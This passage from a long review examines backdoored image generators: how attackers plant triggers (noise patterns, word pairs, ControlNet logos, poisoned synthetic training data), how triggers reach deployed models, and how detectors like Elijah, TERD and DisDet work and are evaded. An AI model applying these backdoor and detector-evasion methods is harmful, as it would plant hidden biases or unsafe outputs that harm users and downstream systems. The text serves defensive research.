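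All 11 backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 3 had slightly worse FID scores than the clean model, by between 0.2% and 6.5%. Some of their CLIP scores were better than the clean model's and some were worse. A user who requires an FID score at least as good as the clean model's would reject all 11, while a user who accepts a "similar" score would probably accept them all. But the strict rule would also reject many clean models, because FID varies from one set of samples to the next, and a second test of the same clean model would come out worse than the first about half the time.

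### Backdoors that a user would catch

Some backdoors worsen a model's FID on clean data. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues also backdoored a diffusion model that generates CelebA-HQ faces, and its FID rose by between about 25% and 85%. The design studio in the earlier example, which expected an FID of 8, would have measured between 10 and 14.8. With an independent pass mark, it would have had good reason to reject the model. Chou and colleagues believe more work could lower the scores, but that is a prediction.

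The same research group had improved the FID on the same collection of faces a year earlier, so the faces alone can't explain the damage. It depends on how the attacker makes the backdoor, and even small changes in method can do serious harm. One digit generator that Rawat and colleagues built in a follow-up test had an FID of 277.5, about 36 times that of the clean model, and its trigger also worked less well than in the main experiment. Ten of the 70 CIFAR-10 diffusion models scored worse than the clean one, the worst at 55.42 compared with 14.83 for the clean model. A careful attacker would not publish models like these.

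*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of output quality on clean inputs, covering nine published methods for backdooring diffusion models, some in several variants. It gives no scores for clean models alongside, so its results only allow the methods to be compared with each other. Four of the methods produced models trained on CIFAR-10. Three of these models had FIDs between 13.50 and 19.71, and the fourth had an FID of 58.19.

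For most of the text-to-image models, Lin and colleagues added a second test that doesn't depend on an average of image features. They had the language model GPT-4o list the objects and details in a prompt, turn each into a yes-or-no question, and answer it about the generated picture. For "three black dogs", one question would be whether the picture contains any dog. The score is the percentage of details that are present.

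Nine of the backdoored text-to-image models went through both tests. Seven had FIDs between 17.67 and 21.34, and their pictures contained 83% to 86% of the requested details. The other two did worse on both measures. One had an FID of 38.25 and included 71% of the details, and the other had an FID of 105.20 and included 19%. A user could tell that something was wrong with the last model by looking at its pictures, because most of what the prompt asked for was missing.

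The benchmark also suggests that backdoor methods can do worse when people other than their inventors test them. When Lin and colleagues tested the method from Chou and colleagues' 2022 paper, it had an FID of 18.21, worse than most of the original CIFAR-10 versions, which had scored below 14.83. The two groups' set-ups differed, so this is only a hint.

A user can also notice a backdoor if it leaks, meaning that the model produces the target for clean inputs. In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou and colleagues put triggers into the captions given to a text-to-image model. They left its text encoder unchanged, so a caption sometimes turned into nearly the same numbers with or without the trigger. The rest of the model then couldn't reliably tell the two captions apart and was about as likely to produce the target for either. One trigger worked well on a dataset of captioned faces but badly on one of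 captioned Pokémon drawings.

This kind of leak helps the user. If the model often produces the target for both kinds of caption, anyone who tries a few dozen ordinary prompts will see the same unrelated picture repeatedly, and if it rarely produces the target for either, the backdoor hardly works. FID is a less dependable guide to leaks. The backdoored models had slightly better FIDs than the clean model on the faces, but not on the much smaller Pokémon collection of 833 pictures.

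The utility check is therefore good at catching backdoors that make the model worse at its ordinary job, if the user's pass mark doesn't come from the attacker. It is also good at catching backdoors whose target appears in ordinary use at least once in every few thousand outputs, if the user looks at the pictures and a person would recognise the target as out of place. A backdoor that does neither will pass. Most of the backdoored models in these experiments came close enough to the clean model's quality that a user without the original for comparison would have had little reason to reject them.

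## How could the trigger reach a model that the attacker no longer controls?

A backdoor does nothing until somebody supplies the trigger, and after the download the user supplies the inputs. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, William Aiken and colleagues object to much of the backdoor research on diffusion models on these grounds. Earlier papers report that a trigger in the starting noise produces the attacker's chosen output almost every time, but the user's software generates that noise and the attacker cannot alter it. Aiken and colleagues argue that, however well hidden the trigger is, the threat is realistic only if something in normal use can activate the backdoor at a rate the attacker controls.

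The objection concerns the first factor in a simple product:

chance of the target in one use = chance that the trigger arrives × specificity

Papers mostly measure specificity. If a user runs the face generator with the eyeglasses trigger privately, the chance of the trigger appearing is practically zero, because ordinary noise almost never contains the pattern. A studio that generates faces from its own noise therefore has little to fear from that backdoor, even if the backdoor works perfectly when triggered.

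Rawat and colleagues list several degrees of attacker control. An attacker may control the whole input, as an insider might, control part of it, or know only that the user has deployed the model. An attacker may also know the seed, the number from which the software computes its supposedly random noise. The same seed always gives the same noise, so the publisher can predict the noise if a user runs its sample code with a fixed seed. The user can remove that risk by choosing a new seed.

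Researchers have given four replies to the objection, and each applies to some users and not to others.

### Services that take inputs from strangers

Many companies put a model behind a website where anyone can type a prompt or upload a picture. An attacker can supply the trigger there just by becoming a customer.

*Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) tested a backdoor that suits such a service. The backdoor was in a ControlNet, an add-on network that makes an image generator follow a guide picture, such as an outline drawing. The trigger was a small logo in the guide picture, and the target was a "not safe for work" image. An attack counted as a success when an automatic filter flagged the output and the output closely resembled the target. Of 12 backdoored ControlNets, ten succeeded at least 89% of the time, and the other two succeeded 64% and 74% of the time. The backdoor almost never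 worked when the ControlNet's influence was set below 0.4 on a scale that ran up to 1. The operator chooses that setting, but a low value also weakens the guidance the operator wanted.

Lapid and Dubin say that the ControlNets behave normally without the logo. Their quality scores compare a backdoored model's outputs with and without the trigger, so the scores are weak evidence that its outputs without the trigger match those of a ControlNet with no backdoor.

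A customer who uploads the logo to get an offensive picture isn't harmed by it, and the company is harmed only if the service shows the picture to other people or the attacker publishes it to embarrass the company. The danger is more direct in the system that Li and colleagues studied, where a diffusion model cleans up pictures before they reach a classifier. The model is meant to accept pictures from outsiders, including hostile ones, so the attacker can send one with the trigger. They report that this cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 80%, while the diffusion model's normal work hardly suffered.

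This reply is convincing for public services, although their operators can screen inputs. It gives no reason to think that a private user is at risk.

### Words that innocent people type

A user might type the trigger by accident if it is an ordinary word. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes image generators that responded to "burger", "coffee" and "drink" with pictures of McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola products. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) uses ordinary words as triggers in models that process both pictures and text, because most earlier backdoors in such models need someone to insert a trigger on purpose.

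*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test. Its triggers are pairs of common words, and the backdoor works properly only when both are in the prompt. The picture still shows what the user asked for, but with one extra feature. For example, if a user asks for a doctor reading a book, the doctor in the picture is usually dark-skinned. The attacker might want to advertise, or to spread political propaganda or a stereotype.

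An earlier version of the paper, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), gives results for six backdoors in two versions of Stable Diffusion. For each condition, the researchers wrote or collected 300 prompts and generated 20 pictures from each, or 6,000 in total. A second AI model then checked every picture for the extra feature. On a sample of 500 pictures, its answers matched those of human judges 98% of the time for skin colour and 90% for a top hat. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the backdoored model, followed by the figure for the same model without a backdoor.

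| Trigger words | Extra feature | Neither word in prompt | One word | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 0% / 0% | 9.8% / 4.4% | 64.6% / 12.0% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 6.8% / 6.8% | 21.7% / 19.9% | 50.2% / 13.5% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 14.1% / 12.2% | 36.2% / 27.6% | 68.8% / 43.9% |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 7.0% / 6.4% | 48.8% / 15.3% | 68.5% / 8.6% |
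| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 7.7% / 7.3% | 32.6% / 13.2% | 80.8% / 18.2% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 4.5% / 3.5% | 9.9% / 6.6% | 47.4% / 6.9% |

When both words were present, the feature appeared 3.7 to 8 times as often in five of the six cases. In the sixth, old Chinese people eating, it appeared only 1.6 times as often, because the clean model already produced it 44% of the time. Utility barely changed, with the CLIP score always staying within 0.1 of the clean model's, on scores of about 20.

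The backdoors work when somebody types both trigger words, but the evidence suggests that people rarely do, although the paper describes the triggers as common. Naseh and colleagues took many of their prompts with one trigger word from two large collections of real prompts, but found too few with both words, so they had GPT-4 write all of those. They also searched about 400 million picture captions. The most frequent pair, "Chinese" and "eating", appeared in 1,873 of them, or about one in 210,000, and "professor" and "cinematic" appeared together in only seven. Captions are not prompts, but a single user could easily work for years without typing one of these pairs.

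An attacker who wants to influence the public needs a large number of users, any of whom might type the trigger words. At a rate of one prompt in 210,000, a service that handled a million prompts a day would set off the backdoor about five times a day. That much traffic requires a popular model, and according to theCUBE Research's figures, a small share of the models on Hugging Face receive nearly all the downloads. A backdoored model that few people download may therefore never receive a prompt that contains its trigger.

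### Generators that make training pictures

Aiken and colleagues answer their own objection with the example of a user who downloads a generator to make training data for another model. Suppose a company wants to train a classifier for road signs but has too few photographs, so it uses the generator to make a thousand pictures of each sign. The generator includes a small pattern in some pictures of one sign. The company trains its classifier on the pictures, and the classifier learns to associate the pattern with that sign. Later, somebody shows the classifier a different sign with the pattern on it, and the classifier misidentifies the sign.

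Nobody has to give the generator a special input, because the company's ordinary request for that sign is enough. But somebody still has to get the pattern into the classifier's input, so this reply moves the objection to a different model, which the attacker may be able to reach more easily. Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, but a classifier that sorts a company's internal photographs may never receive a picture from outside.

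Three recent studies tested the idea. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), Lu, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures, using CIFAR-10 and ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their generators put a faint pattern into pictures of one class and left the labels correct. Aiken and colleagues trained their classifiers entirely on generated pictures, using CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs and a new set of Canadian and American signs. Their pattern was a small magenta square, chosen because software could count it easily.

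The table compares each backdoored generator with a clean one. The last column shows how often the classifier assigned pictures with the pattern to the attacker's chosen class.

| Study and data | Change in generator's FID | Change in classifier's accuracy on clean pictures (percentage points) | Success with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | −0.04 to +0.44 | −0.4 to −0.1 | 63% to 99.6% |
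| Lu and colleagues, ImageNet classes, new generator | +0.59 to +0.90 | −1.8 to −0.6 | 52% to 67% |
| Lu and colleagues, ImageNet classes, Stable Diffusion | +1.77 to +2.16 | −1.7 to −1.3 | 47% to 64% |
| *TEMPO-Diffusion*, CIFAR-10 | −1.79 to +3.16 | −4.7 to −0.8 | 49% to 96% |
| *TEMPO-Diffusion*, German signs | −1.03 to +0.90 | −2.2 to +0.1 | 18% to 99% |
| *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Canadian and American signs | −0.39 to −0.11 | −0.9 to +0.2 | 29% to 100% |

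The text of *TEMPO-Diffusion* reports an accuracy loss of about 12% on CIFAR-10, but the paper's results show a loss of at most 4.7 points against the clean-data baseline. The change in FID also depends on the denoising method. With four other methods, the FID for the German signs rose by 4.6 to 6.3 points, so a user of one of those methods would have a better chance of noticing.

A company that downloaded a backdoored generator to improve its classifier would probably be satisfied if it tested only the finished classifier. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained with pictures from a backdoored generator were still more accurate than those trained without generated pictures. On the ImageNet classes, for example, accuracy rose from 82.4% to about 85%.

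In *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) tested whether one generator could infect many classifiers. They trained classifiers of at least 11 designs on pictures from a backdoored Stable Diffusion, together with 8% of the real pictures from three standard datasets. They report that the backdoor spread widely across these designs without the attacker taking part in training the classifiers, and that earlier backdoors failed at least one of their four tests. Their claim that it could reach "virtually an unlimited number" of models is an extrapolation, but the spread across designs matters because an attacker can't know which design a user will pick.

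These backdoors are still imprecise. Aiken and colleagues wanted the square to fool the classifier only on one particular sign, but it also worked on other signs. They conclude that such narrowly aimed attacks on classifiers are not yet practical.

### Harm without any trigger

Rawat and colleagues argue that a backdoor can harm a company even if no one supplies the trigger. If it becomes known that the company's model can produce illegal or offensive material, they expect the chief compliance officer to shut the model down at once and order a review of everything made with it. In the worst case, the company would have to show that the model had never produced a forbidden output. A company that had used the model to make training data and kept no record of it could not show this, and might have to scrap the resulting products and tell its customers why.

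This is a prediction about how companies behave, and Rawat and colleagues give no example of it happening. It also requires someone to reveal the backdoor, which the attacker can do by publishing the trigger.

The argument is more persuasive for some models than for others. A generator of nursery rhymes that can also produce hate speech, to take one of their examples, has clearly been tampered with, and its owner would struggle to explain it to parents. The argument is weaker for large text-to-image models because people already know that carefully written prompts can get forbidden pictures out of many of them. If the possibility of a bad output were enough to shut a model down, companies could hardly use such models. With these models, the damage would come mainly from the news that a stranger had planted the behaviour.

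### If users can set it off, testers can find it

The second and third ways for the trigger to reach the model make the backdoor easier to find. The utility check can miss a trigger that never occurs in normal use, but if ordinary requests can set off the backdoor, a tester who makes ordinary requests may set it off too.

The results in *TEMPO-Diffusion* support this. When the researchers asked for the affected class in the usual way, the magenta square appeared in 2.7% to 28.5% of the pictures. Even at the lowest rate, someone looking at 100 pictures of that class would have about a 94% chance of seeing at least one square. In two of the three kinds of backdoor they tried, those pictures also showed the wrong thing, such as a different road sign from the one requested. The third kind kept the sign correct, which makes it harder to notice, but on the two sets of traffic signs it succeeded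 only 18% to 64% of the time, compared with 79% to 98.5% for the backdoor that mixed in pictures of every other sign.

Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which a rarer pattern is less likely to turn up in a sample, but the classifier also learns less from it. When their CIFAR-10 generators reproduced the pattern less consistently, the attack's success rate fell from 63–99.6% to 14–76%.

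Using ordinary words as triggers has another drawback for the attacker, because the effects can spread to other prompts. In Naseh and colleagues' experiment, the word "professor" alone raised the share of women from 14.7% to 59.7%, even though the backdoor was meant to require "cinematic" too. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) altered models to produce unsafe pictures from harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". Prompts they had not targeted were also affected, partly because the concepts were similar. They then developed a version that was harder to notice, so the spread is not inevitable. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) describe a comparable "semantic drift" in models with a backdoor in the text encoder.

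However, a tester may try too few prompts to include a trigger that users later type. If the pair "Chinese" and "eating" appears in one prompt in 210,000, a tester who tried 10,000 typical prompts would have about a 5% chance of including it, while a service that handled ten million would receive it almost 50 times.

The tester may also see the target and not recognise it. One picture of a dark-skinned doctor reading does not show that a model is backdoored. The tester would need dozens of pictures from similar prompts, and some idea of what a clean model produces, to notice that the proportion was odd. Naseh and colleagues point out that users are more likely to notice a feature that is in nearly every picture, so an attacker has reason to make it appear less often. When they tried to detect their own backdoors, they assumed that the tester already knew the trigger words. *Implicit Bias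 Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a hidden bias that needs no change to the user's prompt and varies from picture to picture, which would make even a large sample hard to judge.

The faint patterns in Lu and colleagues' study are even harder to detect, since a person could look straight at one and miss it. In all three of the study's main comparisons, the pattern that worked best on the classifier also worsened the generator's FID the most. But the change was only 5% to 9%, and a user would need the FID of a comparable clean generator to notice it.

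## What can a user find by examining the model before accepting it?

The utility check uses only a model's outputs, but anyone who has downloaded the model also has its weights. With this white-box access, the user can study the network's design, watch individual neurons while it runs and, most importantly, calculate which inputs would lead to a given output. To do this, software computes a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the input would bring the model closer to that output. By following the gradient in small steps, the user can reach an input that a million random draws would almost certainly miss.

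The user still has to decide what to search for. Detection methods for image generators differ mainly in how much they assume about the backdoor, and some of those assumptions are hard for a user to check.

### Inspecting the design and the weights

Rawat and colleagues suggest looking for five warning signs in the files themselves:

- separate routes through the network that exchange no information
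- large blocks of zeros in the weights, which can separate the neurons within a layer in the same way
- unusually large biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results
- operations that stop software from computing useful gradients
- many more weights than similar models have

A user can examine a model without knowing the trigger or the target, but does need to know what a normal model looks like. That can be hard to judge, because clean models for the same task can differ greatly in size. In the study, one clean generator of handwritten digits had more than 2.3 million weights and another had 195,000, so a large model is not suspicious in itself.

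Whether inspection works depends on how the attacker made the backdoor. The crude kind mentioned earlier consists of an ordinary generator, a second generator for the target, and a switch between them. The switch reveals the backdoor, because standard generators have no such switch. Rawat and colleagues could also detect backdoors that enlarged the layers of their small generators, because the enlarged layers contained zeros that indicated a backdoor, though recognising them took expertise.

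The inspection did not reveal the backdoor in StyleGAN. The backdoored copy had about 4.7 million more weights than the original, an 18% increase, but the weights looked normal, and Rawat and colleagues did not think the extra size would immediately raise suspicion. A user who knew the size of Nvidia's original could notice the difference.

If the attacker retrains the existing weights without changing the model's design, the user may find nothing unusual. The face generator with the eyeglasses trigger is an example.

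A user can also watch the network as it runs. Rawat and colleagues suggest looking for "sleeper" neurons, which stay inactive on clean inputs, and for outputs that change sharply after tiny changes to the weights, but they do not include these checks in their comparison of defences. Lin and colleagues found some support for the idea in one backdoored diffusion model, where certain neurons responded much more strongly when the trigger was present, especially in the early denoising steps. But they found these neurons by comparing inputs with and without the trigger, which a user checking a downloaded model cannot do.

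### Searching for a suspected target

Instead of waiting for an odd picture to turn up, a user can search for the input that produces it. The search starts from a random input, compares the model's output with a picture the user suspects, and follows the gradient towards a closer match. Its result is the smallest distance it can find:

smallest value of ‖*G*(*z*) − suspected picture‖² over all inputs *z*

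Rawat and colleagues ran this search from five random starting points on the 11 small backdoored generators they had also tested by drawing a million outputs. They searched for the devil's face, which was the target in all 11. A distance near zero means the search recovered the target almost perfectly.

| Generator | Clean model | Backdoored, search succeeded | Backdoored, search failed |
|---|---|---|---|
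| GAN, handwritten digits | 821 | 0.002 to 0.10 (3 models) | 816 (1 model) |
| Variational autoencoder, handwritten digits | 961 | 0.02 to 0.37 (3 models) | none |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | 263 | 0.002 to 0.51 (3 models) | 363 (1 model) |

The search exposed nine of the 11 backdoors, all nine unambiguously. Random sampling had shown a difference in only three of the same models.

Both failures involved GANs with enlarged layers, which structural inspection could detect. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the gradients vanished inside these models, so the search had nothing to follow. Their more effective version of the search requires considerable knowledge of how the attacker built the backdoor. A user can at least check whether the gradients are close to zero, and treat a failed search as uninformative if they are.

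The more serious limitation is that the researchers gave the search the exact target. A user who doesn't know the target can look for outputs unlike the training pictures or the model's usual outputs, but the results in the table don't show how well that works. A company worried about a specific output, such as a particular person's details appearing in supposedly anonymised records, could search for it, but nobody can search for every picture an attacker might have chosen.

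A match can also be misleading, because even the clean, original StyleGAN can reproduce many pictures quite unlike its training data if someone sets its internal numbers directly. The search therefore has to stay within the inputs that the model normally accepts. This restricted search seemed to Rawat and colleagues to be the only way to detect their backdoor in StyleGAN.

### Elijah and the search for the trigger

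Trigger inversion lets a user look for a backdoor without knowing its target output. The user searches for an input pattern that acts like a trigger, then examines what the model produces from it. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) presented the first such method for diffusion models. Three of the paper's 11 authors had earlier created two of the three backdoor methods it was tested against.

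Elijah relies on a regularity that these backdoors leave in the denoising steps. In ordinary starting noise, each pixel is random and averages zero over many draws. If someone adds a trigger, the average is no longer zero but equal to the trigger pattern. A backdoored model has to keep track of this shift from one denoising step to the next, or it would lose its way to the target. As a result, a faint copy of the trigger should appear in the network's estimate of the noise:

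average noise estimate for (noise + *τ*) ≈ *λ* × *τ*

Here *τ* is the trigger pattern and *λ* is the strength of the copy. An and colleagues tried several values of *λ* on some of their models and chose 0.5, which gave the best detection.

The examination has four steps:

1. The software starts with a random pattern *τ* and adds it to a batch of noise grids.
2. It runs only the first denoising step, averages the network's estimates, and measures how far the average is from *λ* × *τ*. It then uses the gradient to adjust *τ* and reduce the difference. For many of the models, the researchers repeated this 100 times.
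3. It adds the final pattern to 16 new grids of noise and generates a complete picture from each.
4. It measures how much the 16 pictures differ from each other and how noisy they are.

The search produces a pattern for every model, including clean ones, so the user needs the last two steps to tell whether the model is backdoored. A good pattern should make a backdoored model produce the same smooth picture repeatedly, while a clean model should produce varied pictures or poor, noisy ones because it wasn't trained to respond to such a pattern. The recovered pattern usually differs from the attacker's trigger, but it can still activate the backdoor.

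None of this needs training data, and it should take little compute. An and colleagues give no running time for detection, but 100 rounds with 100 small noise grids amount to 10,000 runs of the network, plus the work of computing gradients. Generating sixteen pictures at 1,000 steps each adds 16,000 runs. Generating 10,000 pictures for an FID by the same method would take ten million. A user with enough compute for that utility check therefore has enough for Elijah, but also needs someone on the staff who can operate research code.

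The researchers tested 151 clean models, some of them from Hugging Face, and 296 backdoored ones. The models were of three types, used 13 denoising methods between them, and mostly generated CIFAR-10 pictures or reduced CelebA-HQ faces. In the main test, a standard classifier was trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones, then was tested on models backdoored by a method absent from its training examples. It was right in 98% to 100% of cases.

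For users who have no backdoored models to learn from, An and colleagues set a threshold using only clean models, at a level that would wrongly flag 5% of them. Detection rates were 100% for six of the seven groups of models and 92% for the other when the only measure was the similarity of the 16 pictures. They ranged from 96% to 100% when the only measure was noisiness.

These figures are impressive, but the tested models carried backdoors made by three published methods, all of which the researchers had studied when they designed the detector. The researchers also tried to build backdoors that would escape it, using their full knowledge of how it worked, and report that the backdoors themselves then failed to work. This is encouraging, but people who test their own defence may overlook some attacks.

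### Repairing a model that fails the test

A user who finds a backdoor can delete the model, but An and colleagues offer a repair for users who want to keep it. The repair keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference and retrains the weights with three aims. The model should respond to noise with the recovered pattern as the frozen copy responds to plain noise, keep its own response to plain noise unchanged, and continue to do well in ordinary training. The ordinary training requires either about 10% of the original data or pictures that the model has generated.

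The third aim was necessary. Without it, 20 small updates disabled the attacker's trigger, but Elijah could then find another pattern that still produced the target. With all three aims, the repair reduced the trigger's success rate by 99% and raised FID by 3%, on average.

In the cases An and colleagues plotted, the trigger still worked almost every time after ordinary fine-tuning on 10% of the clean data, while the repair reduced its success to zero within five passes through the data. A studio that fine-tunes a downloaded face generator on its own photographs may therefore leave a backdoor in place.

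### Later methods and their assumptions

Elijah assumes that the copy of the trigger in the noise estimate has a fixed strength. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *TERD* that the strength depends on how the attacker made the backdoor. Their analysis gives a strength of zero for TrojDiff, one of the three published methods.

TERD avoids the problem with a subtraction. It adds the same candidate pattern to two different grids of noise and works out the error in the network's estimate for each. In a backdoored model, the true trigger shifts both estimates by the same amount, so the shift cancels out even though the user doesn't know its size:

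error for the first grid − error for the second grid ≈ 0

TERD searches for a pattern that brings this difference close to zero. It also favours larger patterns, because the search might otherwise return an empty one. The calculation also needs the target picture, which the user doesn't have, so TERD starts where the images are almost pure noise. The target hardly matters there, and random noise can replace it. TERD then refines the first estimate by running several denoising steps.

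Mo and colleagues also replace the test on the generated pictures. Elijah's test relies on a trigger producing nearly the same picture each time, but a TrojDiff backdoor can have a collection of varied pictures as its target, and a model with such a backdoor might pass. TERD instead measures the statistical difference between ordinary noise and noise with the recovered pattern. Mo and colleagues report that TERD detected 100% of backdoors and raised no false alarms on picture collections of several resolutions.

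*PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) keeps Elijah's basic idea but searches for the trigger over several denoising steps. This requires knowing how strongly the trigger appears at each step. Truong and Le show mathematically that, for the method in Chou and colleagues' 2022 paper, the strength at a given step is the same for every trigger. A user can therefore measure these strengths by planting a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model. This takes more computation than Elijah because the user has to retrain the copy, then compute gradients through a chain of steps. Truong and Le used only the first ten of 1,000 steps because they lacked computing power.

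They criticise Elijah's strength of 0.5 as an unjustified guess. But their own formula, with the noise levels from their experiments, gives a strength of almost exactly 0.5 at the first step. Elijah's value was therefore a good choice for this kind of backdoor, and any improvement probably comes from using more steps.

PureDiffusion did much better than Elijah when Truong and Le compared them on ten combinations of trigger and target in models trained on CIFAR-10. On average, the patterns that Elijah recovered produced the target 50% of the time, and those from PureDiffusion did so 89% of the time. The percentages for individual combinations are all multiples of 6.25, so each probably comes from only 16 pictures. Elijah's pattern never produced the target in one case, and it made the model produce nearly identical pictures, the sign that Elijah's own test relies on, in only three of the ten.

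This is hard to reconcile with the detection rates of nearly 100% that An and colleagues reported. Truong and Le used some triggers that the earlier tests had not, and they ran a competitor's software, which researchers don't always tune as carefully as their own. Their experiment also provides little evidence of how many models PureDiffusion would classify correctly, because they measured the quality of the recovered triggers, included no clean models, and reported neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

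Diff-Cleanse, another method from 2024, differs from Elijah in how it repairs the model. According to Lin and colleagues, it first recovers a trigger and then prunes the model by removing selected neurons. Its success therefore depends on how well it recovers the trigger. *Backdoor Sentinel* argues that triggers vary too much to be recovered reliably, and that pruning, like other drastic repairs, can noticeably reduce picture quality.

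*Backdoor Sentinel*, from February 2026, doesn't try to recover a trigger. Its detector records the network's noise estimates while a picture takes shape and measures how much they change between neighbouring steps:

change at step *t* = average squared difference between the estimates at steps *t* and *t* − 1

*Backdoor Sentinel* measures changes that stay within a stable range with clean prompts but jump at certain steps with a trigger. The method needs 500 clean samples to establish the normal range, but not the model's weights. Across five kinds of backdoor, the paper reports an average detection accuracy 11% better than earlier defences, with negligible extra computing, and a repair that disabled 98.5% of triggered samples.

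This method is little help to a user deciding whether to accept a model, because the jump appears only when somebody supplies the trigger. It belongs with other detectors that work while the model is in use.

Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion are also limited because they look for triggers only in the starting noise. Mo and colleagues leave out triggers in written prompts because, they argue, users can easily defend against them by cleaning the text encoder or inspecting the material. But triggers in the starting noise seldom threaten a private user, so the methods with the best results detect the less pressing kind of backdoor. They would miss the pairs of ordinary words that Naseh and colleagues used as triggers.

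### The defences in an independent comparison

Each team above tested its own method on models of its own choosing. In *BackdoorDM*, Lin and colleagues ran several defences on a common set of backdoored models. They tested Elijah's repair on diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much the repair increased the average squared pixel difference between the trigger's output and the target. A larger number means a better repair.

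| Backdoor method | Increase in distance from the target | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | +0.36 |
| *VillanDiffusion* | 0.13 | +1.53 |
| TrojDiff | 0.04 | +11.65 |

The repair worked well on the first model but did little for the third, whose FID rose from 19.71 to about 31. An and colleagues had reported almost complete success against TrojDiff, with FID only 3% to 4% worse. The benchmark's weak result fits Mo and colleagues' objection that Elijah makes the wrong assumption about TrojDiff, though that result comes from a single experiment.

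On a model with a fourth, newer kind of backdoor, Elijah's repair left the trigger working exactly as before, but the model's FID improved from a poor 58.19 to about 19. A user who judged the repair by repeating the utility check would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

TERD did better, but on a different task. Lin and colleagues used it to tell noise with a trigger from plain noise, and it made no mistakes on models with the three kinds of backdoor in the table. TERD uses the trigger it has recovered to do this, so it must have recovered a usable one from each model. The benchmark does not include rates for how well Elijah or TERD tells backdoored models from clean ones, so those figures, which matter most to a user at download, still come from the methods' inventors.

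Lin and colleagues also tested two defences against triggers in prompts, using a text-to-image model with an FID of 28.81. T2IShield locates the trigger words and edits the model so that they lose their effect. The other defence slightly changes every prompt to try to break any trigger. Both weakened the backdoor somewhat, but T2IShield raised FID by about 36 points and changing the prompts raised it by about 110. Mo and colleagues' confidence about prompt triggers therefore looks premature. Lin and colleagues conclude that current defences against backdoors with a fixed target picture are limited.

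### What a positive result means

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times that it flags a model, if backdoored models are rare. Suppose that one model in 10,000 on a hub has a backdoor. This figure is only an illustration. Suppose also that a detector finds every backdoor and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, the rate for which An and colleagues set their thresholds. If users scanned a million models, the results would be:

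| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Clean | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Of the 50,095 flagged models, 100 would have a backdoor, or about one in 500. A user who got a positive result would have good reason to examine the model further, but would be wrong to accuse the publisher on that result alone.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. No experiment described here is nearly large enough to demonstrate that. An and colleagues held back about 30 clean models for testing, and a detector that wrongly flags almost 10% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 30. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would require testing about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

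A flag is more likely to be right if the user already has reason to suspect the model. If one in ten models from its source had a backdoor, the same flag would be right about 69% of the time.

Trigger inversion also gives the user images to inspect as well as a score. If the recovered pattern makes a face generator draw the same cat 16 times, and does so again with fresh noise, an innocent explanation is hard to believe. If the 16 images are only slightly more alike than usual, the flag is probably one of the many false positives.

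A negative result also lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor. That chance falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 120,000 if the similarity measure detects 92% of backdoored models, the lowest rate An and colleagues found. But this calculation applies only to backdoors like the ones in the tests. Han, Zhao and colleagues report in *UIBDiffusion* that a later attack escaped both Elijah and TERD, so a clean result from either should give a user little confidence that a model is free of newer kinds of backdoor.

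## What can a user still do after putting the model to use?

A user who found nothing wrong with a model before accepting it can still take precautions while using it. Software can screen each request for signs of a trigger. The user can also change the model, or the way it generates pictures, to try to disable any backdoor it might have. Unlike searching the model beforehand, screening doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger, because the trigger is in the input when an attacker uses the backdoor. But the screen has to run on every request, and any alarm it raises on a clean model is false.

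### Testing the starting noise

The simplest screen looks only at the noise from which a picture starts, so it needs no access to the weights. Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, rely on the fact that the numbers in ordinary noise follow a bell curve. Adding a trigger pattern changes that distribution. Their test has three steps:

1. The software sorts the numbers in the grid into 50 ranges and works out the share in each range, *p*.
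2. It compares these with the shares in ordinary noise, *q*, by adding up *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all the ranges. The total is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they differ.
3. It rejects the grid if the total exceeds a threshold.

Sui and colleagues set the threshold three standard deviations above the average score of ordinary noise, so that about 99.8% of clean grids pass. For CIFAR-10 models the threshold was 0.067, while grids with triggers from two published backdoor methods scored 0.183 and 0.269 on average. The gap was even wider for a model that generates small pictures of faces, and the test caught all of these triggers.

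Checking each grid should add almost no delay. A CIFAR-10 grid contains 3,072 numbers, and sorting them takes far less computation than running the network once. The check wrongly rejects about one grid in 500, but this hardly matters because the software can discard that grid and draw another.

The perfect detection rate applies only to those older triggers. Sui and colleagues later made triggers that passed the test at least 99.8% of the time, as often as ordinary noise does. Most attackers also can't reach the noise input that the test checks. *T2IShield* (2024) adds that backdoors in text-to-image models may leave the noise unchanged, in which case DisDet can't detect them.

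### Comparing several outputs

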